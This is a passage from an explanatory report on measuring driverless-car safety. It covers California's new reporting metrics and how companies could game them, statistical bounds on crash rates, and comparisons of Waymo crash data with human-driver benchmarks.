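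The DMV defines an immobilization much more narrowly than the CPUC defines a stoppage event. If the DMV's definition had applied during the power cut, at most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops would clearly have counted, because the cars resolved the rest by driving on. Some of the 63 might not have counted either, since Waymo included cars that it retrieved from outside the flow of traffic. The California State Assembly paper uses the power cut as an example of immobilization, but the DMV's definition would have excluded most of the long stops.

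Companies must also indicate whether several of their cars were immobilized at the same time, but only if the cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of one another. Cars stuck at junctions three streets apart wouldn't meet that test. The DMV could still find such simultaneous stoppages by comparing the times and coordinates in the reports, though it might have to wait months for those reports from a commercial service.

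### How companies could game the metrics

A company can lower its immobilization count by leaving a car where it is. A stop counts if a remote driver takes control and clears the lane after three minutes, but not if a remote assistant advises the car for 25 minutes while it blocks the lane and the car then drives off. A company that cared mainly about the count would keep giving advice, which is what the fire chief had complained about. The DMV could remove this incentive by also counting every lane blockage that lasts more than two minutes, however it ends.

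The reporting form adds some confusion because it lists a remote assistant's command as one of the ways a car left the lane. Companies may therefore disagree about whether to include such stops, which would make their figures not comparable.

Companies have more discretion in reporting system failures, because they decide whether a takeover followed a malfunction or a poor decision by the ADS. They can't leave out a failure because a simulation turned out well, as they could with disengagements, but they can still classify the event as something else. A failure in a driverless car may also fall under neither metric. If a sensor fails and the car pulls over to the kerb, nobody has taken over from the ADS and no active lane is blocked, so the company reports nothing even if the car has to be towed.

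Gaming the braking metric could directly endanger people. Suppose a company limits its cars to a deceleration of 4.9 m/s², just below the threshold. It will never have to report a braking event, but its cars will take longer to stop. The braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 35 mph, or 15.6 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 15 metres. At 4.9 m/s² it needs about 25 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and both cars brake at once, the first stops in time, while the second hits the pedestrian at nearly 16 mph.

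A company is unlikely to impose such a crude limit, because a serious crash would harm it far more than a poor braking record. Smaller adjustments are more plausible, such as making the software slower to brake hard when it has low confidence in what it has detected. That could reduce both needless and necessary braking, and regulators couldn't tell the two apart from the count alone. Companies can also reduce the count safely by having their cars slow down earlier. The DMV should check whether collisions have become more frequent or more severe over the same period before treating fewer braking events as a sign of better driving.

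A company can also reduce the count without changing the software, by testing on streets with limits below 35 mph or telling test drivers to brake before the ADS does. The metric covers only braking by the ADS, and the driver's intervention counts as a system failure only if there was a malfunction.

For each braking event, companies must report what the ADS perceived, with "no recognized object" as one option. This should help identify some needless stops. But if the software misclassifies a shadow as a pedestrian, the company may correctly report that the ADS perceived a pedestrian, because it must report what triggered the braking rather than what was there. The DMV would need the camera footage to discover the mistake.

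Mileage is the hardest of the four to falsify, but a company can still choose easy miles. Cars that circle quiet streets at night add miles but meet little traffic, which lowers the per-mile rate of all the other events. Companies don't have to report their miles by type of road or time of day, so outsiders can't correct for this.

None of the four metrics would necessarily have captured the work-zone incidents that led the DMV to ban Waymo from freeways in November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". A car that drives through a work zone without stopping, braking hard or hitting anything adds only to its mileage. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours.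 These notices fill part of the gap, but they too depend on someone seeing the car.

The DMV does not appear to have published any of the new monthly or quarterly data as of early December 2026. Published data may be incomplete, because the rules let companies redact what they consider confidential business information if they justify each redaction.

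## How many miles it takes to measure a crash rate

Any observed crash rate depends partly on luck. Two equally safe fleets can each drive a million miles, and one can have two crashes while the other has six. Luck matters most when crashes are few, so the rate of the worst crashes, which are also the rarest, takes the most miles to measure.

### What a record of zero crashes can show

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson model, which assumes that crashes happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the true rate is λ crashes per million miles and a fleet drives m million miles, the expected number of crashes is λm. The probability of seeing exactly k crashes is:

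P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1. For zero crashes, the formula becomes P(0) = e^(−λm).

Suppose a fleet has driven m million miles without a crash. Its true rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a clean record unlikely. By convention, researchers rule out any rate that would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound:

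e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λm = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/m

After one million crash-free miles, the fleet has shown only that its crash rate is probably below three per million miles. To show that it crashes less often than human drivers, whose rate is h per million miles, it needs about 3/h million crash-free miles. The table applies this formula to the human crash rates in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of streets other than freeways in four urban areas.

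| Crash type | Human drivers involved, per million miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 4.06 | 0.74 million |
| Injury | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million |

Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million miles that the study covered. That gives an upper bound on their fatal crash rate of 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Over the same distance, average human drivers would expect to be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes, and they would have none about a third of the time.

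### Why RAND's figure was 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, used essentially the same calculation and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. This is twice as large because the rate it used for human drivers is half as high, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, while Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes, so a two-car crash that kills one person adds one to the first count and two to the second. Kalra and Paddock also used all US roads in 2013, including freeways, which tend to be safer per mile than city streets.

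RAND's "Driving to Safety" calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week in 2026, and at that pace it would cover the same distance in about 16 months. But it drives most of those miles as a commercial service, so the public is exposed to the risk before there is enough evidence about deaths.

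### How the requirement grows once crashes occur

If a fleet has had k crashes, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer crashes would happen only 5% of the time. Each crash raises the bound, and the fleet must drive further to bring it down again.

| Involvements in fatal crashes | Upper bound per million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below the human 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/m | 136 million |
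| 1 | 4.7/m | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3/m | 286 million |
| 5 | 10.5/m | 477 million |

The row for zero fatal crashes no longer applies to driverless cars as a group. The first fatal crash involving one happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Self-driving companies have reported two deaths since 2021, but it is unclear how many involved a driverless Waymo. If one did, Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026 give an upper bound on its fatal crash rate of 0.017 per million miles, which is below the human rate. If both did, in separate crashes, the bound is 0.023, just above the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

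The same problem affects common crashes when a fleet is new. Waymo had two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles, about half the human rate of 4.06 per million miles in the IIHS study. But the upper bound on Waymo's rate was 6.3, well above the human rate, and average human drivers would have two or fewer collisions in about 23% of million-mile stretches.

Measuring a rate precisely takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. With x crashes, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so narrowing it to 20% takes about 96 crashes. Kalra and Paddock estimate that reaching this precision for deaths, at the 2013 rate, would take 8.8 billion miles.

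The distance also depends on how much safer the cars are, since large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, according to Kalra and Paddock. With the higher IIHS rate, their formula gives 5.6 billion. But if the cars' fatal-crash rate were 80% below the human rate, 286 million miles would give a better than 80% chance.

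This is why Waymo can already report a clear result for serious injuries. Its published figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, though the comparison could have other sources of error.

### Software that keeps changing

The Poisson model fits a fleet whose cars and driving conditions stay the same, but a self-driving company keeps changing both. A software release may fix one fault and introduce another, and a new city or road type may bring situations that the cars handle worse. Failures can also cluster, as they did when Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco during the 2025 power cut.

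According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the software version that the claim covers. Applied strictly, this rule would reset a company's mileage to zero with every update. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a new release every four weeks, so each release gets 16 million miles. That is enough to show an injury rate well below the human one, but even with no deaths, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is still more than eight times the human rate.

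Even a count of injury crashes would show only a large deterioration. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 per million miles, a release would have about 11 injury crashes in its four weeks. A release that was 30% worse would have about 14, and chance alone often changes a count by three.

Pooling miles from all software releases solves the shortage of data but can hide a bad release. Suppose a fleet has had 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and a new release then has 15 in 5 million. The new software crashes three times as often, but the pooled rate rises by less than 10%.

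Waymo combines miles from different software releases in most of its safety research because separating them would weaken the statistics. It also says that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Waymo had reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so it drove more than a third of its June 2026 total in the last six months of that period. The growing share of recent miles keeps the combined crash rate fairly current, but only while the fleet keeps growing quickly. Waymo uses separate checks before each release to decide whether the new software is safe enough.

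*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* describes a way to keep some of the old evidence after a system changes. An assessor states what is known about the relationship between the failure rates before and after the change, and the old miles count for more if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. The method can also be used when the same car moves to a new environment. Its weak point is the assumption that the new version is no worse, because a fix for one fault can easily cause another, and the assessor needs evidence from outside the mileage record to rule that out.

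In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) modelled the trend instead. They fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo disengagements, during which the company kept updating its software. This approach uses old data while allowing for change, but it can't predict when a release will make things worse. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, for the reasons already given.

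Missing detail can undermine any of these methods. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If a log records only the total number of failures, such as four in 50,000 decisions, an assessor can't tell which kind they were. They found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also describe earlier work on staged deployment, in which a company limits its early exposure and expands as safe driving builds confidence.

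### Borrowing evidence from other cities

Insurers face the pooling problem whenever they must set a price for a city where a company has barely driven. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts with an established insurance method that blends each city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

blended rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

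The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and equals w/(w + K), where w is the city's mileage. K is larger when rates fluctuate more within each city, and smaller when the cities' true rates differ more from one another.

Jang used 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. The automated driving system was verified as engaged in all of them. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

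| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate per million | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record got half the weight. This is surprisingly high, because under the Poisson model, Phoenix's 134 crashes would put its rate between about 2.4 and 3.4, which would justify a weight close to 1. Jang instead measured how much the rates varied within each city between software versions and quarters. They varied far more than the Poisson model would predict, either because the true rates were changing or because the mileage estimates were poor.

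The mileage estimates are rough. Jang interpolated between Waymo's published totals and split the result among cities according to their shares of all miles through December 2025. Phoenix had 40% of those miles, but Waymo's later figures imply it had only about 23% of the miles driven in the first half of 2026. Jang therefore probably assigned Phoenix too many miles and Austin too few, which would exaggerate the difference between their crash rates.

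Jang's fuller model also adjusts for software version and, when estimating a city's crash rate, gives more weight to data from similar cities. Jang measures similarity using features such as road layout, population and human crash records. To test the model, Jang hid one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. Treating all cities as identical worked badly, since simple pooling would predict about 345 crashes in Phoenix, which had 134. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better, but adding the similarity measure didn't detectably improve the predictions. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to show whether the measure helps.

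The paper is less informative about software. About 99% of the crashes had the same version label, which may cover many updates, and Waymo publishes no mileage by version. A version can therefore look safe just because few cars ran it.

This seems to have distorted the forecasts for new cities. Jang predicts 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston, all far below the lowest observed rate of 2.90. The forecasting formula leaves out the software version, although the model estimates that the main version raises the crash rate about sixfold. Including it would bring the forecasts to roughly 4 to 7 per million, in line with the rates in existing cities. An insurer should not use the published forecasts, but the blending method is a reasonable compromise between relying only on limited local data and ignoring it.

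### Whether small events predict severe ones

Minor crashes and near misses happen often enough to measure within weeks. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which would cut the required driving to about a million miles. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and air bags would still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. The proposal works only if a self-driving car's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as a human driver's.

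Waymo's figures suggest that its injury crashes are less often serious than those of human drivers. In its human benchmark, about 6% of injury crashes cause serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but they included three. Estimating the danger from minor crashes would have overstated it in this case. It could also understate the danger of a system that rarely scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian while driving at 40 mph.

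*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injury severity in self-driving crashes, also found that different conditions matter at different levels of harm. Crashes without injury were associated with localized, controllable conflicts, while the most severe outcomes depended more on speed and road type. It recommends monitoring particular scenarios rather than total crashes. For instance, repeated low-speed contacts while parking indicate a different risk from repeated conflicts with moving cyclists.

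The evidence for hard braking is better, but it supports using it to measure how dangerous roads are. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and lanes. However, twice as much hard braking went with a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California, so an analyst who applied Virginia's relationship to California would badly misjudge the risk.

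Another method estimates crash risk from near misses. Researchers measure, for example, how many seconds remained before two vehicles would have collided if neither had changed course. They fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to zero seconds, the point of collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews this approach, known as extreme value theory, including work that used self-driving cars' sensor data to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Extending the curve assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, but a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian at all may hit them without any near misses beforehand. An estimate of crash probability also doesn't show how badly anyone would be hurt.

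Li and colleagues cite two tests for an early indicator. It should have similar causes to the crashes it stands in for, and the two should rise and fall together. For a self-driving system, the second test should compare software versions or companies as well as roads. A regulator could record near misses for each software release, use them to predict the number of serious crashes, and later check the prediction. Waymo has had about three serious crashes in its driverless history, too few to validate an indicator alone, so the test would need data from several companies.

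### Which companies publish their mileage

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator to publish driverless mileage voluntarily. Waymo releases totals by city and by small map area, along with a list of crashes that researchers can match to NHTSA's files. It does not break the miles down by software version or by whether a passenger was aboard, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate for a city but not for a software release.

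Other companies publish little or no mileage data, according to Teoh and colleagues. Outsiders therefore can't calculate their crash rates or tell whether they are improving. They can't calculate even the 3/m bound, because a company with no injury crashes may have driven ten million miles or ten thousand. Analysts can guess the mileage from fleet size, but if the guess is twice the true figure, the calculated crash rate will be half the true rate.

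*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, which doesn't require mileage data. This can reveal, for example, that junction crashes make up an unusually large share of one company's total, but not that they are unusually frequent. Two companies might each have ten junction crashes over the same distance, while one has ten other crashes and the other has 90. Junctions would then account for half of the first company's crashes and a tenth of the second's, even though their cars crash at junctions equally often.

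California's new mileage reports could fill much of this gap for the state if the DMV publishes them. Teoh and colleagues want a national requirement to report miles by month, location and whether a person was supervising. Their proposal does not include the software version, so researchers still could not calculate a crash rate for each release.

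## Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars seem either almost twice as likely to crash as human drivers or about a third as likely, depending on which crashes an analyst counts. The federal files list 372 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars on public roads from July 2021 to December 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Police recorded 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same cities. But in the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 64 of the 372 crashes to the police, or 1.28 per million miles.

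### Why dividing crashes by miles is not enough

Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes, including about a third of those that injure someone, according to IIHS. Some crashes do too little damage to meet the legal threshold for reporting, usually $1,000, and some drivers don't report crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, had to report crashes that caused any damage until June 2025. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

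Analysts can also get the units wrong. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An analyst who uses the lower figure overstates robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers' by a factor of about 1.8.

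Abraham and colleagues' comparison has several such mismatches. They compared 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles with a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Their incidents, drawn mostly from news reports, came from several states and included near misses, while the autonomous miles came only from California. They advised readers to treat the comparison with caution, but these mismatches seem to make it uninformative.

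Human crash rates also vary within a single city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes a self-driving company that first tested in parts of San Francisco where people crashed less often than the county average. After the company opened a commercial service, it drove more in dense districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30% above that average. Researchers therefore need a human benchmark, which is the human crash rate adjusted to match the places and conditions in which the ADS drove.

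### How IIHS cleaned the federal reports

Teoh and colleagues had to discard most of the federal records before they could compare anything.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All records for Level 4 vehicles, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| After merging duplicates and updates | 977 |
| After removing events off public roads, events that weren't crashes and crashes with the ADS off | 738 |
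| After removing two with incomplete narratives | 736 |
| Judged police-reportable | 159 |
| Police-reportable and involving a Waymo | 89 |
| Police-reportable and involving a driverless Waymo | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because GM and Cruise both filed reports, as did Waymo and the contractor that handled its test drivers. The events that weren't crashes included cars running over small debris. The researchers counted the ADS as driving even if a test driver had switched it off to avoid an imminent collision.

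The three researchers then read each narrative to decide whether the crash was police-reportable. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An inflated air bag always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain usually did not if the person then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups as reportable, or 22% of the 736 crashes.

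Judging the crashes differently would change the result, but probably not reverse it. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 25 were a "yes" and 39 a "maybe". Counting only the 25 would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate instead of 68%. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the other 308 crashes. Three people reading the same narratives are unlikely to have made that many mistakes in one direction.

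As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the federal reports mentioned police involvement, such as an investigation. The reports did so for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The researchers took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes as reportable, but that is doubtful. The reports mentioned police involvement in about 180 crashes, including about 92 of the 577 "no" crashes, which is more than the 159 crashes the researchers judged reportable.

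Police may attend a minor robotaxi crash that they would ignore if a person had been driving, so the 159 isn't necessarily too low. But even if the same percentages applied to driverless Waymos and every crash with police involvement counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 59% below the human rate.

### Results by city

Teoh and colleagues calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes in California, Arizona and Texas and from federal estimates of miles driven. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The table's ranges for individual cities come from applying the Poisson model to Waymo's crash counts.

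| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.63) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 (0.13 to 3.7) |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

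Waymo's Austin data included too few crashes to show much about whether it was safer than human drivers there. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and estimated that its injury crash rate there was 84% below its own benchmark for human drivers.

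Waymo had the same problem in September 2025 with Atlanta, where it had no reported crashes, and Mountain View, where it had two. Waymo (2025) made no comparison for either city because the company had driven too few miles there. That was right, because reporting a 100% reduction for Atlanta would have been as misleading as presenting Austin as a sign of danger.

Waymo also drove in a different mix of cities from human drivers as a whole. About a third of its miles were in San Francisco, where the human rate was lowest. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there raises the overall ratio only slightly, to 0.33.

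The human crash rate in San Francisco may be low only because police in the area record fewer minor crashes. About 53% of the drivers in police-reported crashes there were in a crash that injured or killed someone, compared with 44% in Los Angeles, which has the same reporting threshold. If police around San Francisco do record fewer minor crashes, the study understates Waymo's advantage in that city.

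Some of the results by crash type are also based on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but Waymo had only three such crashes, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Its rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% below the human rate. That result is based on only four crashes, but the gap is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

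### Waymo's own comparisons

Jang reports that Waymo's researchers found that the company's police-reported crash rate was 55% below the human rate over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, and its injury crash rate was 80% below. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo now updates the results on its website, and they cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas.

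| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Air bag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Air bag inflates in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

To build its benchmark, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then weights the human crash rate in each small map area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles, even if people drive mostly in the suburbs.

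Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%, but both of its rates were much lower, at 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was lower partly because IIHS left out minor injuries that people probably wouldn't report. Comparing the two sets of human rates by city shows where the researchers disagree.

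| City | IIHS human injury rate per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the 32% correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The uncorrected Waymo and IIHS benchmarks nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. This is partly because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the crowded streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach should be fairer in principle, but the gap is large enough that someone other than Waymo should examine it. If the IIHS rate were used with the same correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's current San Francisco injury rate would be about 64% below the human rate, rather than 90%.

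The choice of benchmark has an even larger effect on claims about how many people robotaxis have protected. In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the injury crashes expected from human drivers minus Waymo's actual total, assuming at least one injured person per crash. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 510. Waymo's cars are very probably preventing injuries, but the estimate of how many depends on several assumptions.

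### What insurance claims add

Insurers' crash records don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment for damage or injury. Over Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims.

A second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which had fewer claims than older cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's advantage is therefore not mainly due to its cars being newer.

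Liability claims partly separate the crashes that a driver causes from those that happen to them. If a human driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, the Waymo is in a crash but will rarely be liable for it. The claims research is not fully independent, because Waymo took part in it. Human drivers may also settle small losses privately, while a robotaxi company is an obvious target for a claim. This would tend to make Waymo look worse, so it can't explain Waymo's better result.

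### The RAVE checklist

Researchers can reach different answers from the same crashes, so a group of them tried to agree on how to make these comparisons. Their *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for studies of how self-driving cars have performed on the road. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

The most important recommendation is to compare self-driving cars and human drivers on the same kinds of crashes and driving. Researchers can match the crashes by comparing only outcomes that both sources record reliably, such as inflated air bags, or by adjusting for differences in reporting. When they can't tell which choice is more accurate, they should test several or choose the one less favourable to the self-driving cars, as Teoh and colleagues did by counting their "maybe" crashes.

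Other recommendations are that researchers should describe the company, places, dates and supervision their study covers, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain their results are. Researchers should also avoid assuming that fewer minor crashes mean fewer severe ones.

Stating crash rates as miles per crash can mislead, because the same gain in miles can represent very different reductions in the crash rate. If one company improves from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash, it halves its crash rate. If another improves from 750,000 to one million, it cuts its rate by only a quarter. The checklist therefore recommends stating crashes per mile.

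Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for self-driving companies, including four at Waymo, and two were the IIHS researchers who later led the 2026 study. The advice is sound, and following it often makes a company's results look less impressive, so there is little sign of bias. But it leaves researchers wide discretion, so two studies can follow it and still produce severalfold different estimates of the crash rate for San Francisco's human drivers.

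Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues suggest limiting that discretion by publishing benchmarks and choosing the reporting period before the results are known. This would stop a company from trying many comparisons and publishing only the flattering ones. They also want outside researchers to have access to the data. An international standard based partly on the checklist is in development.

### Comparing types of crash without mileage

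Jang's November 2026 study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, then compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the crashes into federal categories based on their narratives.

Jang used several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all of them. Two differences met this standard. Turn-across-path crashes, in which one vehicle turns in front of another, made up a share of driverless crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56.

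The evidence is stronger for single-vehicle crashes than for turns across another vehicle's path. The federal form records whether a car hit a fixed object, and comparing the model's labels with that field showed that the model had placed too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so the true share is probably even smaller. The form has no such field for turns across another vehicle's path. When Jang used a rougher measure based on which vehicles were turning, the difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Waymo's rates are also lower, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 97% fewer involving a single vehicle, but Waymo accounts for about four-fifths of Jang's driverless crashes.

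Towing was a poor sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car was towed, while in 159 only the other vehicle was. Damage alone would not explain this difference, because self-driving cars are usually the ones that other vehicles hit, often while the self-driving car is stopped. Companies tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, for instance after a knock to a sensor. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of self-driving crashes as of human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes remained.

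The form's field for driver type can also affect which companies' crashes an analyst studies. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None", but Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who selects only "None" gets 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including "Remote" adds other companies' crashes, but also any in which a person was steering from elsewhere.

The narratives have gaps because the companies write them. Jang's model classified 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as unreportable because the narrative didn't mention the police. It did the same for 18% of crashes in which an air bag inflated and 7.5% of those with an injury. Teoh and colleagues avoided the air-bag problem by using the form's air-bag field, but their other judgments depended on what the companies chose to write.

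Companies also describe crashes from their own point of view, which seems to have influenced the model's answers. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact points to determine which vehicle hit the other. The model also changed its answer about whether a crash was reportable in about 18% of tests in which Jang edited an irrelevant detail.

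Teoh and colleagues concluded that coding narratives by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow, so software will probably have to do more of the reading. They would rather NHTSA collected better data in the first place, and they propose standard codes for damage and injury, a clear record of who or what was driving at impact, and a ban on redacting whole narratives, as Tesla did for its robotaxis until 2026.

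### Objections to the comparison

The IIHS result and Waymo's own studies both depend on mileage that Waymo supplied, so their agreement can't rule out an error in that mileage. But for Waymo's true crash rate to match the human rate, the company would have had to report three times its true mileage, since 64 crashes at the human rate correspond to about 16 million miles. State regulators now receive mileage reports that they can use to check the company's figures. The human mileage is arguably less certain. The federal estimate for Phoenix fell by 18% in 2024 while San Francisco's rose by 29%, possibly because of a data error, although Teoh and colleagues found that this did not change their conclusions.

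Empty cars are a more serious problem for injury comparisons. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in police-reportable crashes were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone aboard. Jang found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often self-driving and human crashes caused injuries.

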